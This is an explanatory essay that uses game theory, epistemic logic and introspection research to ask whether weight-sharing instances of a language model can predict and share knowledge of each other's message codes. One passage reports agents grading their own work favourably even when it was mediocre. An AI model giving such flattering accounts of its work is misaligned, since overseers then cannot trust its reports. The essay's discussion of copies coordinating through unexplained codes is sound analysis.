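# Does sharing weights give copies of a model common knowledge of how each encodes and reads messages?

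## The question: one model, two instances, one message

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces a continuation. What it computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. An operator can load the same weights onto many machines and run them side by side. Each run is an instance, and instances with the same weights are copies of each other. In much current software, copies exchange messages. One writes an instruction or a report, and another has to act on it.

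Both copies compute the same function, so the writer may be able to know how the reader will take the message, as a person can usually say what they themselves would make of a sentence. If so, a further question is whether the copies have common knowledge of how each encodes and reads messages, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In both questions, "know" can have a modest sense, in which an instance knows how its copy will read a message if it can work out the right answer and its choice of message depends on that answer.

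### A note about forty files

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to clean up an old program of forty files. The first instance, A, reads them all and finds faults in some. It then starts a second instance, B, with the same weights, to make the repairs, and passes it a note. In one version the note is a sentence: "Repair the files that parse dates and leave the others alone." In another it is a list of the forty file names with an x or an o beside each, and no key. B has to decide whether x marks a file to repair or a file that has passed inspection. People use x both ways, since teachers put it beside a wrong answer and people filling in forms use it to select a box. If B reads the marks the wrong way round, it will rewrite all the sound files and leave the faulty ones unrepaired.

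Apart from the missing key, this arrangement is ordinary. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets an agent start subagents, which are separate instances that handle part of a task. A subagent's conversation normally starts fresh. The parent can pass it only a single string of text, its prompt, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Anthropic says that user-defined subagents run by default on the same model as the conversation that starts them. Nous Research, which develops the Hermes agent, warns in its documentation that subagents "have zero knowledge of the parent's conversation history".

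The same situation arises when one instance takes over from another. In an earlier version of a system for long programming jobs, engineers at Anthropic periodically cleared the agent's input and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. This worked only if the handoff contained enough information for the new agent to continue. In a later version, the agents communicated through files, and before each stretch of work, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that checked it agreed in writing on what would count as "done". Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineers judged the written agreement useful even though the agents shared weights.

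### Weights, context and the two rules

Apart from chance, only B's context can make one of its outputs differ from another. The context is everything in B's input when it produces the output, including the note, its standing instructions and any files it has opened. An instance's context can differ from its history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a full log of events outside the model's input. The surrounding software selects from that log and may transform the selection before passing it to the model. An event that is in the log but not in the input has no effect on the next output.

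The model turns a context into text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a forward pass it runs the context through the weights once and arrives at a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the context and repeats the process. With θ for the weights, the whole procedure defines a function

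π_θ(output | context),

the probability that a model with weights θ produces a given output from a given context. B's reading of a message m is then

π_θ(reading | c_B, m),

where c_B is everything in B's context other than m itself. A reading may be an interpretation that B would state if somebody asked, or simply what B does next, such as opening file 7 and editing it. This assignment of probable readings to messages is B's reading rule. A has a rule that runs the other way, from what it means to the signal it writes. That rule is its encoding, π_θ(m | c_A, s), where s is the thing A means to convey ("file 7 is faulty") and c_A is the rest of A's context.

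Both formulas use the same θ but different contexts, and a function can return very different values for different inputs. In the Anthropic system, for example, agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. The engineers found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical through its instructions than to make the producing agent critical of itself.

### Two perfect codes

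The list of x's and o's is an example of a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set out in *Convention* (1969). Skyrms describes it as a game in *Signals* (2008). Nature picks a state at random. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players receive the same payoff, which is positive if the act is correct and zero otherwise. The signals initially have no meaning. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the sender's rule as a map from states to signs and the receiver's rule as a map from signs to acts, so the two together map states to acts.

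The smallest interesting version has two states, two signals and two acts. For each file the states are "faulty" and "sound", the signals are x and o, and the acts are "repair" and "leave". If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver a different act for each signal, there are two possible sender's rules, S1 and S2, and two possible receiver's rules, R1 and R2. With a payoff of 1 for each file that B treats correctly, the average payoff per file is:

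| | R1: repair on x, leave on o | R2: leave on x, repair on o |
|---|---|---|
| S1: x for faulty, o for sound | 1 | 0 |
| S2: o for faulty, x for sound | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four pairs are perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems, and both have the same payoffs. Skyrms points out that swapping the two signals in both rules of any pair leaves the payoffs unchanged, and this swap turns one perfect code into the other. A game with n states, n signals and n acts has n! perfect codes, or 3,628,800 when n is ten.

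A's choice therefore depends only on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B following R1. Then S1 has an expected payoff of p and S2 has an expected payoff of 1 − p, so S1 is better if p is above one half, S2 is better if p is below it, and the two are equally good if p is exactly one half. B's choice depends on what it expects of A in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007) gives a social example with the same payoffs, in which two people want to meet for dinner, have two restaurants to choose from, and care only that they end up in the same one.

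Copies do not escape this difficulty just by being alike. Skyrms also considers a single population in which each individual has a plan for both roles, with one rule for sending and one for receiving. One of the four possible plans combines S1 with R2. Two individuals who both follow that plan are identical and fail every time, because each writes x for "faulty" and reads x as "leave". Their signals still carry as much information as those of a perfect code, in the statistical sense of shifting the probabilities of states and acts. Sharing weights gives A and B the same plan if their contexts also match, but the plan's rule for reading may still not reverse its rule for writing. A language model could fail in this way if its training had taught it to mark up lists by one convention and interpret them by another.

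Repetition can solve the problem. Skyrms reports a proof that, in the two-state game, simple learning by reward arrives at one of the two perfect codes with probability one. But A and B have only one note and no record of past successes, so anything that leads them to use the same code must already be in their weights or contexts.

### Ordinary language and arbitrary codes

If the note is in plain English, a large community has already settled what its words mean. Those meanings are conventional, since another word would have served as well as "repair". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis holds that a community uses a language L when its members are truthful in L (they utter a sentence only if they believe what it means in L) and trusting in L (they believe what they hear). Each member believes that the others do the same, which gives each a reason to conform, and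 some other language could have filled the same role. Everyone knows all of this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A language model learns those public meanings from its training text, so B can act on "repair the files that parse dates", but so could an instance of a different model trained by another company. Success with a plain English note is therefore poor evidence that sharing weights contributes anything. An arbitrary code, whose meanings ordinary language does not fix, is a better test. Lewis's example was the lantern signal of the American Revolution, one light if the British came by land and two if by sea. Two lanterns do not resemble a boat, but the signal works so long as everyone involved agrees on what it represents, according to the documentation for a simulation in NetLogo, a programming environment.

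Few real signals are perfectly arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends for instance on how likely a given solution was to emerge in the first place. The letter x has associations, and a model's weights will probably favour one reading of it over the other in a given context. Such a leaning could help two copies, because both have it. It helps the sender deliberately only if the sender can find out which way it goes. (How copies might choose between codes when there is no leaning at all is a problem for decision theory.)

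### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The copies understand each other because they are the same model" can mean at least three things.

The claim can mean that the copies have the same reading rule. This is true by definition, because for any context c and message m, π_θ(reading | c, m) is the same whichever copy computes it, apart from small numerical differences between machines. But the context is an input to the rule, so copies with different contexts can read the same message differently. When *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an identical deployment elsewhere is themselves, the scenario has to stipulate the same context, objective and preferences as well as the same parameters.

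It can also mean that the sender is able to predict what the reading rule yields for this message. Two identical calculators multiply by the same rule, but one shows the other's answer only if someone enters the same numbers. *PCT and Beyond*, a 2016 paper on communicating systems, formalizes the step that copies would need to take. The sender chooses a signal by searching over the interpretations the receiver might give it, which requires an estimate, ĥ_r, of the receiver's reading rule h_r. The paper proposes using the sender's own rule as the estimate: ĥ_r ← h_s. This is an approximation when the sender and receiver are two people. The weights introduce no error between copies, but the sender still has to apply the rule to the receiver's input to obtain the result.

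Evidence that language models can do something like this is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at predicting their own responses to hypothetical prompts. But all of them scored only marginally above chance when they had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would use. Those models are now old, but the task they did badly on is close to predicting which arbitrary code a model will choose, since those options are also equally good.

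In the remaining sense, both copies know all this about each other. Suppose A correctly predicts that B will take x to mean "repair", and marks the list accordingly. B then repairs the right files. B may not know that A made a prediction, or that a copy wrote the list and not the programmer. If so, they have communicated successfully without common knowledge of the code. Lewis assumed common knowledge in his analysis, but later philosophers have disputed whether a convention requires it. Skyrms's learners reach a perfect code with no beliefs about each other. So a test in which one instance reads another's message correctly may show that their rules are compatible, and even that one predicted the other, without showing that either knows what the other knows.

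Predicting B's reading does not require shared weights either. An observer with quite different weights, or none, could predict B's next reading well from a long record of how B has read such lists. For copies, the question is whether A can make that prediction from its own workings, without such a record.

### What the sender needs

For A to derive B's reading in that way, four conditions have to hold.

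- B must have the same weights, and A must have grounds to rely on this. In Claude Code the default is only a default. A user can assign a subagent another model, and the parent can request one when it starts the subagent. According to Anthropic, the built-in subagent for searching code runs on an Opus model under some types of account when the parent conversation runs on Fable, a different Claude model.

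- A must know B's context, or at least every part of it that affects the reading. A knows the note, since it wrote it. But a fresh subagent's context contains more than the note, including its own system prompt and often files that describe the project. Claude Code also offers a fork, which copies the parent's conversation so far and so brings c_B much closer to c_A.

- A must be able to carry out the computation. The quantity it needs is π_θ(reading | c_B, m), and A's own forward passes run on c_A. It has to reproduce the effect of B's input inside its own processing, or run another copy on that input and look at the result.

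- Sampling must not upset the answer. If the model reads x as "repair" with probability 0.9 in B's context, A can compute that figure exactly and B will still take the list the other way one time in ten.

When all four hold, A can reliably predict what B will do with the list. B has the list but so far no information about how A arrived at it.

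## What common knowledge requires, and what identical weights supply

A can predict B's reading correctly without the two copies having common knowledge of the code. In accounts from philosophy, economics and computer science, a group usually gets common knowledge from something that every member has and can tell the others have.

### Lewis's public basis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, even if each student thinks that only she knows it. If one student then says it aloud, everyone hears her and can tell that the others heard her too, so the fact becomes common knowledge.

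Lewis's account in *Convention* explains what the announcement contributes. In the formal version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a fact E is common knowledge in a group when some further fact, the basis, meets these conditions:

- Everyone in the group knows that the basis holds.
- Anyone who knows that it holds can infer that everyone knows it holds.
- Anyone who knows that it holds can infer E.

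Lewis also requires the members to know that they share "rationality, inductive standards and background information". Each can then assume that the others draw the same conclusions from the basis as she does. A student who hears the announcement infers that the instructor will be late, so she knows that her neighbour infers this too. Her neighbour reasons the same way and knows the same about her. Each further level comes from applying this step to the previous result.

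The hierarchy has infinitely many levels, but that alone does not rule out common knowledge between copies. Lewis defines common knowledge by what agents have reason to believe, whether or not they ever work it out. (He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that such beliefs are true.) *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) instead describes common knowledge of E as a single state S in which everyone knows both that E holds and that S holds. Agents in that state do not have to learn the levels one at a time. *Being realistic about common knowledge* (Paternotte, 2011) argues, however, that every existing account is either too strong for individuals with limited cognitive powers or too weak to describe their state.

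### A fact that both know without common knowledge

The economist Robert Aumann gave a definition of common knowledge in 1976 that one can check by inspection. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) restates it. The definition starts with a list of the possible states of the world. Each agent has a partition, which groups together the states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state in the group that contains the actual state.

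Suppose that some programming projects include a short file, the key, which says that x marks a faulty file. A always checks for a key. The software that starts B usually loads the key into B's context if there is one, but it sometimes fails to, and A cannot see whether it did. When B has no key in its context, it cannot tell whether one exists. There are three possible states:

| State | Does a key exist? | Does B's context include it? |
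|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |

A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, so its partition is {1, 2}, {3}. B cannot tell state 2 from state 3, so its partition is {1}, {2, 3}. Let E be the fact that a key exists, which holds in states 1 and 2, and suppose the actual state is 1. A knows E, because E holds throughout {1, 2}. B knows E, because E holds in {1}. But A cannot rule out state 2, where B does not know E. So E is mutual knowledge, but A does not know that B knows it.

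To test whether a fact is common knowledge, one merges any groups that overlap, whichever agent they belong to, until none do. (Economists call the result the meet of the partitions.) The fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the merged group that contains the actual state. In the example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} share state 2, so they merge into {1, 2, 3}. No key exists in state 3, so E is not common knowledge.

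Halpern and Moses express the same test as a path. The path starts at the actual state, and each step leads to a state that some agent cannot distinguish from the one before. For E to be common knowledge, it must hold in every state that such a path can reach. A cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, and B cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3, so a path leads from state 1 to state 3. Both copies have read the key and so rule out state 3, but E fails there, so E is not common knowledge.

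### Why acknowledgements do not close the gap

B could write back to confirm that it has the key. A would then know that B knows, but B would not know whether the confirmation had arrived. Halpern and Moses study this difficulty through the coordinated attack problem, a story from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

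No number of messages is enough. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for a joint attack. The general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general would have to attack even if it didn't arrive, so one fewer message would also be enough. Repeating this argument leads to the conclusion that the generals would attack with no messages at all, which contradicts the fact that they don't.

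Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when messages may always fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge even if no message had arrived. Guaranteed delivery may not be enough either. If a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and the receiver cannot tell which, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge. A shared clock and a timestamp in the message solve this timing problem.

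Many tasks don't require the certainty that the generals demand. Under suitable assumptions about delivery, a protocol can ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably attacks too. However, *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a long series of acknowledgements falls well short of common knowledge.

Two players each choose between a safe act and a bold one. In the usual situation, each gains 1 if both choose the safe act. In a rarer situation, each gains 1 if both choose the bold act. In either situation, a player who chooses the bold act alone loses L, which is greater than 1, and all other payoffs are 0. Only the first player sees which situation holds. If it is the rare one, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers then automatically acknowledge every message they receive until one is lost.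 Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

In the rare situation, a player who thinks that the other will choose the bold act with probability q expects q − (1 − q)L from choosing it too, and at least 0 from the safe act. So the bold act can be worthwhile only if

q > L/(1 + L),

which is more than one half because L is greater than 1.

Suppose the first player chooses the safe act whenever the situation is ordinary. If the second player receives no message, the situation is probably ordinary, so he should choose the safe act as well. Now suppose the first player has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply was lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Given no reply, the probability that her own message was lost is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half. If it was lost, the second player chooses the safe act,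 so q is less than one half and she should choose the safe act too. The same calculation applies to a second player who has received exactly one message, and so on. Both players therefore choose the safe act however many messages get through, even if ε is one in a million.

Coordination fails more because of the chain of acknowledgements than because of the occasional lost message. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator, so that the two players receive their information symmetrically. They can then coordinate on the bold act even when the situation is at most mutual knowledge, if messages fail rarely enough given the payoffs. In a simple version, the mediator sends each player one message, and each message fails independently with probability ε. A player who receives a message assigns probability 1 − ε to the other player having received one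 too, so both can choose the bold act if ε is less than 1/(1 + L). Copies are often in a similar position, because what they share comes from the same training or the same operator and does not depend on acknowledgements.

### Common p-belief

Common p-belief captures the difference between these two arrangements. The idea goes back to Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). In Morris's version, an agent p-believes a fact if it assigns the fact a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on.

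A shorter test, similar to Lewis's basis, uses p-evident events. An event F is p-evident if both agents assign it a probability of at least p whenever it occurs. A fact E is common p-belief in a given state if some p-evident event F occurs in that state and both agents p-believe E whenever F occurs.

Suppose when a key exists, the software loads it into B's context nine times in ten. Let F be state 1, in which B has the key. In state 1, A assigns F a probability of 0.9 and B is certain of it, so F is 0.9-evident. Both are also certain that a key exists, so its existence is common 0.9-belief, though not common knowledge.

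The electronic mail game has no such event. One candidate is the event that both players have received at least ten messages. If the second player has received exactly ten, he thinks his tenth acknowledgement was probably lost, which would leave the first player with only nine. The event can therefore occur while he gives it a probability below one half, so it is not p-evident for any p of one half or more. Morris gives an example with the same structure in which extra information removes common p-belief. With no information, two agents have common p-belief in a very likely event, with p close to 1. Once each receives partial information that overlaps with the other's like the links of a chain, they no longer have common p-belief in that event for any p of at least one half.

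At each level, common p-belief concerns what both agents believe. A simpler chain, in which A believes E with probability p, A believes that B believes it, A believes that B believes that A believes it, and so on, is not enough, because an agent can assign a high probability to each of two facts without assigning a high probability to both together. Morris constructs cases in which the simpler chain holds almost always with p close to 1, but the agents never have common belief even at a probability threshold slightly above one half.

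### Identical weights as a basis

There is a reasonable argument that shared weights provide common knowledge. Halpern and Moses report Clark and Marshall's distinction between two ways a group can come to have it. Its members can all be present at the same event, such as an announcement, or they can belong to the same community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means. In a computer system, community membership corresponds to information put into the processors before they join the system. Weights are information of this kind, in place before any message is sent, so the impossibility result about messages does not apply.

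The formal theory seems to support this. Halpern and Moses treat a system as the set of its possible runs. In their standard definition, which resembles Aumann's, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds at every point, in any run, that the processor cannot distinguish from the present one. A fact that holds at every point of every run is therefore common knowledge among the processors, even if none of them can tell any point from another. So if A and B have the weights θ in every possible run, it is common knowledge that they share θ.

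This conclusion depends on which runs are possible. Since a subagent may run on another model, a realistic set of runs includes some in which B's weights differ from A's. If A's context is the same in both kinds of run, A does not know that B is a copy, so the two cannot have common knowledge of it. Each hearer perceives a spoken announcement, but neither instance observes that their weights are identical. An instance does not even observe its own weights, although they determine what it writes, somewhat as a speaker's grasp of grammar determines her sentences even if she cannot state the rules.

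Lewis's conditions lead to the same result. If the basis is the fact that A and B have the same weights, each copy knows this only if its context includes that fact or its training has made it a safe assumption. The same is true of each copy's knowledge that the other knows it. Copies meet part of Lewis's requirement on reasoners unusually well, since they draw the same conclusions with the same probabilities when their contexts are identical. But Lewis requires the agents to know that they reason alike, and he counts shared background information as part of reasoning alike. A copy's background information includes its context, which may differ from the other's.

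An operator can create a better basis for common knowledge by putting the same statement in both instances' contexts, for example that x marks a faulty file and that the other instance has received this statement too. If the instances can rely on this statement, it meets all of Lewis's conditions, even if they are instances of two different models.

### Computing a function and knowing what it outputs

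Suppose A and B have common knowledge that they share θ, and also of B's full context c_B. The remaining condition is that they can infer the code from this. Standard epistemic models treat the inference as automatic. In the axioms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an agent who knows a fact also knows everything it implies, and the same is true of common knowledge. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Under it, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic and the digits of a 600-digit number also knows its prime factors, although finding them may be far beyond any existing computer.

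The probabilities π_θ(reading | c_B, m) likewise follow logically from θ, c_B and m, so a logically omniscient agent that knew all three would know the probability of each reading without running the model. Halpern and Moses state explicitly that, under their standard definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it or doing any computation to obtain it. They add that when knowledge has to correspond to what processors can do, it is often crucial to define it in terms of the processors' computing power.

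A's choice of message can depend on the value of π_θ at B's input only if something computes that value and makes it available to A. So the formal sense in which copies have common knowledge of their reading rule is very weak, and would apply equally to two identical calculators.

In some systems for training several AI agents together, the designers do make the agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) common knowledge that the agents can use. One example is the Bayesian Action Decoder, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2019 and tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see the others' cards but not their own. When a player acts, the program considers each private observation the player might have had, works out what the player's policy would have chosen in each case, and rules out the observations that do not fit the action. Every player can make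 the same update because it uses only the policy and public information, so players can convey information about the cards through their moves.

Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning, or MACKRL, published by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in the same year, uses common knowledge that arises while the agents act. If agents can each work out part of what the others observe, for instance because they can see one another, they can base a joint decision on that part. They also share random numbers, so they all choose the same joint action without exchanging messages.

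In both methods, the software can apply a policy to any input the calculation needs. A language model can do this only if the surrounding software lets it run another instance.

### How much the sender needs

A does not need common knowledge to pass on the list. Suppose B reads the marks and acts on them without considering who wrote them or why. Let a correct reading of the list be worth 1, a misreading −L, and not using the code 0. If q is the probability of a correct reading, marking the list is worth q − (1 − q)L on average. This is positive when q exceeds L/(1 + L), the same threshold as in the electronic mail game. If L is 4, the threshold is 0.8, so marking the list is worth 0.5 when q is 0.9 and −0.5 when q is 0.7. If L is 99, q has to be above 0.99.

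In this case, A needs only an accurate first-order prediction, that is, a good estimate of q, and B's beliefs about A don't matter. Whether models can predict their own outputs that accurately is an empirical question.

The threshold is a minimum because A usually has a better alternative to the code than silence, such as a plain English sentence that B is practically certain to understand. If the extra length reduces its value by c, the sentence is worth about 1 − c, and the code is better only if q exceeds 1 − c/(1 + L). With L at 4 and c at 0.05, q has to be above 0.99. So q may be high enough to make the code better than silence but still too low to make it better than the sentence.

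More is needed if B reasons about the sender. If B infers which code A probably used, its reading depends on its beliefs about A, and A has to predict those beliefs. If B also considers what A expected B to think, that adds another order of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a four-floor department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he thinks it likely enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she thinks the same about him, so his decision depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on.

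In the key file example, a second-order doubt can change the right decision. Suppose that B follows the key if it has one and otherwise guesses A's code incorrectly. In state 1, both copies know that the key exists, but A assigns only a 0.9 probability that B knows. If L is 4, the threshold is 0.8, and A should mark the list. If L is 19, the threshold is 0.95, and A should not use the code even though both copies know what it means.

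Some tasks need a fixed number of levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that she is. If k children are muddy, the muddy children can all answer yes the kth time he asks. To do so, they need k levels of "everyone knows that" about the announced fact, and k − 1 levels are not enough.

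For copies, the number of levels that A must consider also depends on how A predicts B's reading. If B writes out reasoning about A before it acts, that reasoning is part of the computation that produces B's reading. If A could reproduce the whole computation, the result would already reflect everything B believes about A, and a single first-order prediction would be enough. A would have to work through the levels one by one only if it tried to reach the answer by argument. However, reproducing the computation may be impossible if B's reasoning includes a prediction of A.

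## How a sender could simulate its copy

A language model could try to reproduce its copy's reading of a message in three ways. It could have the software start another instance on the receiver's input, write out an imagined reading before writing the message, or work out the reading inside the forward pass that produces the message.

### Running a test copy

A can test its note before sending it. It drafts the list of x's and o's, then has the software start a test instance with the weights θ and give it B's context c_B followed by the draft m. The test instance returns a reading, such as "the files marked x need repair". If A meant the opposite, it can swap the marks or add a key.

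With the same weights and the same input, only sampling can make the test instance's answer differ from B's. But A may lack part of c_B, and asking the test instance what x means adds a question that B will never see. A model may also explain the marks one way and act on them in another. A could instead let the test instance begin the repairs and watch which files it changes, but A would have to give it a spare set of files so that a misreading doesn't damage the real ones.

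This method needs very little self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, but they note that one could simply run a model to find out what it does in a given situation. Sharing weights with B helps A only by identifying which model to run, so the method would work just as well if B had different weights and A could start an instance of B's model.

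### Writing out an imagined reading

If A cannot start a test instance, it can imagine B's response in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It might write that B will see forty names with unexplained marks and will probably take x to mean an error. A can then use this prediction, which it made from its own context, when it writes the note.

When A simulates B, it uses the same weights as B but a different input. A's context includes the fact that x means "faulty", which may make that reading seem more obvious to A than it will be to B. A can make its input more like B's by copying B's context c_B and the message m into its working, then continuing as B would. The input then ends as B's does, but it still begins with the rest of c_A, which can influence the continuation.

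A model asked to predict its own response may also fail to recognise that the prompt asks for a prediction. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes this error from predicting the response wrongly. In its example, the model should predict its response to a user called Eliza, but it answers the actual user, Annie, and asks whether she wants to change her name.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can simulate a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) for a limited number of steps if it can write intermediate tokens. A Turing machine can do the arithmetic of a neural network, so a model could in principle calculate its own forward pass by writing out the steps. But A does not have its weights in its context, and a model that uses 70 billion weights for each token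 performs roughly 70 billion multiplications to produce that token.

A can imitate B's output in writing. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a chain of thought operates on the text a model has written and simulates the model's outputs, but not the mechanism that produces them. A good enough imitation of B's output would serve A's purposes.

### Predicting within a forward pass

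A might also choose the right marks without writing out any reasoning. The input is then c_A, the output is the next token of the note, and any prediction of how B will read the note exists only in the network's activations.

Binder and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, which they call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". One layer of the network might arrive at "Fuji", and a later layer might extract the "u". This mechanism is a conjecture, since their experiments measured only behaviour. If A worked this way, one layer would arrive at B's probable reading of x, and a later layer would use that reading to decide which mark to put beside a faulty file.

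Such a process is difficult to distinguish from a guess made without simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that a simulated response would be information that the prompt alone does not provide. But in the tests it examined, a linear probe (a very simple classifier) given only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model itself. A model may also recall a fact about itself that it learned in training, for example that it usually marks errors with an x. Such shortcuts can give A the right answer, but they are likely to fail when a detail of c_B changes the usual reading.

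### The argument from depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, L, and in general B's reading is not complete until the last one. To compute that reading in full and then choose a mark based on it, A would need L layers for the reading and at least one more for the choice, but its forward pass has only L. If this is right, no network can in general, in a single pass, run itself in full and compute something further from the result.

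A transformer computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input. So if c_A contains a copy of B's input, A's network already does something close to B's computation at the end of that copy. But later positions cannot use the finished result. Layer 10 at a later position takes in what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but no layer takes in the final layer's output. The network can use that output only through the token that the software samples from it.

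Nested questions also support the argument. Suppose a network could always compute its own answer to a question and then apply one more step. It could then answer a question about its answer, a question about its answer to that question, and so on. Each level would add a step while the number of layers stayed the same, so enough levels would require more steps than the layers could compute.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit on a similar task. The prompt contains L functions, written out as tables, and a query (w₁, …, w_L). The network has to look up a result in one table and use it to look up the next:

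i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}).

A network with L + 1 layers can do this while staying very small, even for long prompts, but the size of a network with L layers has to grow as a power of the prompt's length. Even a one-layer network can do the task in L steps if it writes out its working.

The theorem says little about any actual model, however. It covers networks in which

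H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that take in information from other positions), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits in each stored number and n is the length of the prompt. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. No useful network is that small, and adding layers makes the limit smaller still. The result also concerns one specially constructed task, and B's reading of a list may be much easier to compute. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes the more general claim, that the depth a network needs grows in proportion to the number of functions it composes, as an open conjecture.

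*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* relies on a different result, which places a single forward pass within TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. This result doesn't establish the depth argument either, because two constant-depth circuits joined end to end still have constant depth. Membership in TC⁰ therefore can't distinguish L layers from L + 1, or even 2L.

The argument is much stronger when B writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each token depends on the ones before it, so if B has 80 layers and reasons for 200 tokens, it reaches its reading after 16,000 layers in sequence. A has only 80 layers in which to predict that reading. Binder and colleagues found that trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or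 the length of their response. They suggest that a model probably cannot simulate responses this long in a single forward pass.

### What may be available early

However, A only needs to predict one property of B's output, which is whether B will repair the files marked x or leave them alone. The models that Binder and colleagues trained had some success predicting properties of short answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. If B acts on the list immediately, its reading of the mark is probably a property of this kind, and the network may determine it some layers before the last.

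A model may be able to partly predict even the outcome of long reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT 5.2 to choose between two options in ethical dilemmas, both immediately and after reasoning. It also asked the model to predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. These predictions matched the reasoned choices more closely than the immediate answers did.

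Naphade and colleagues then looked for the cause in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. In their example, the model's internal preference between the options when predicting began to differ from its preference when answering immediately at layer 60. At that layer, the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt when predicting. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference. They conjecture that broader attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may just make the model think harder about the dilemma, without simulating its later reasoning. A change at layer 60 would also leave only four layers for using the prediction to choose a message.

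### When the reading depends on the sender

Simulation becomes harder if B's reading depends on what B thinks A expected. Suppose B receives the unexplained list and starts a test instance of A to find out which marks A would use. That instance starts a test instance of B to find out how B would read them, which starts another of A, and so on. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that two programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish. In practice, a limit on time or on the number of calls would end the chain at some depth, and the prediction could depend on that depth.

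The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models of how people interpret language, shows what each extra step does. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example from Frank and Goodman (2012). A sender and a receiver both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The sender wants to pick out one of them and may use one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

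A literal receiver, L₀, divides its belief equally among the objects that the word fits. "Blue" fits two of them, so it has a 1/2 chance of meaning the blue square. A sender one level up, S₁, favours words that would lead L₀ to the right object. If all words cost the same, its rule is

S₁(word | object) ∝ L₀(object | word)^α,

where a larger α means that the sender sticks more closely to the best word. With α = 1 its choices are:

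| Object meant | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A receiver one level deeper, L₁, asks which object would have led S₁ to choose the word it received. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "blue" means the blue square is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

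The word "circle" was available and would have identified the blue circle with certainty, so its absence is evidence against the blue circle. Another round of this reasoning raises the figure to 7/11 (about 0.64), and further rounds bring it towards 2/3.

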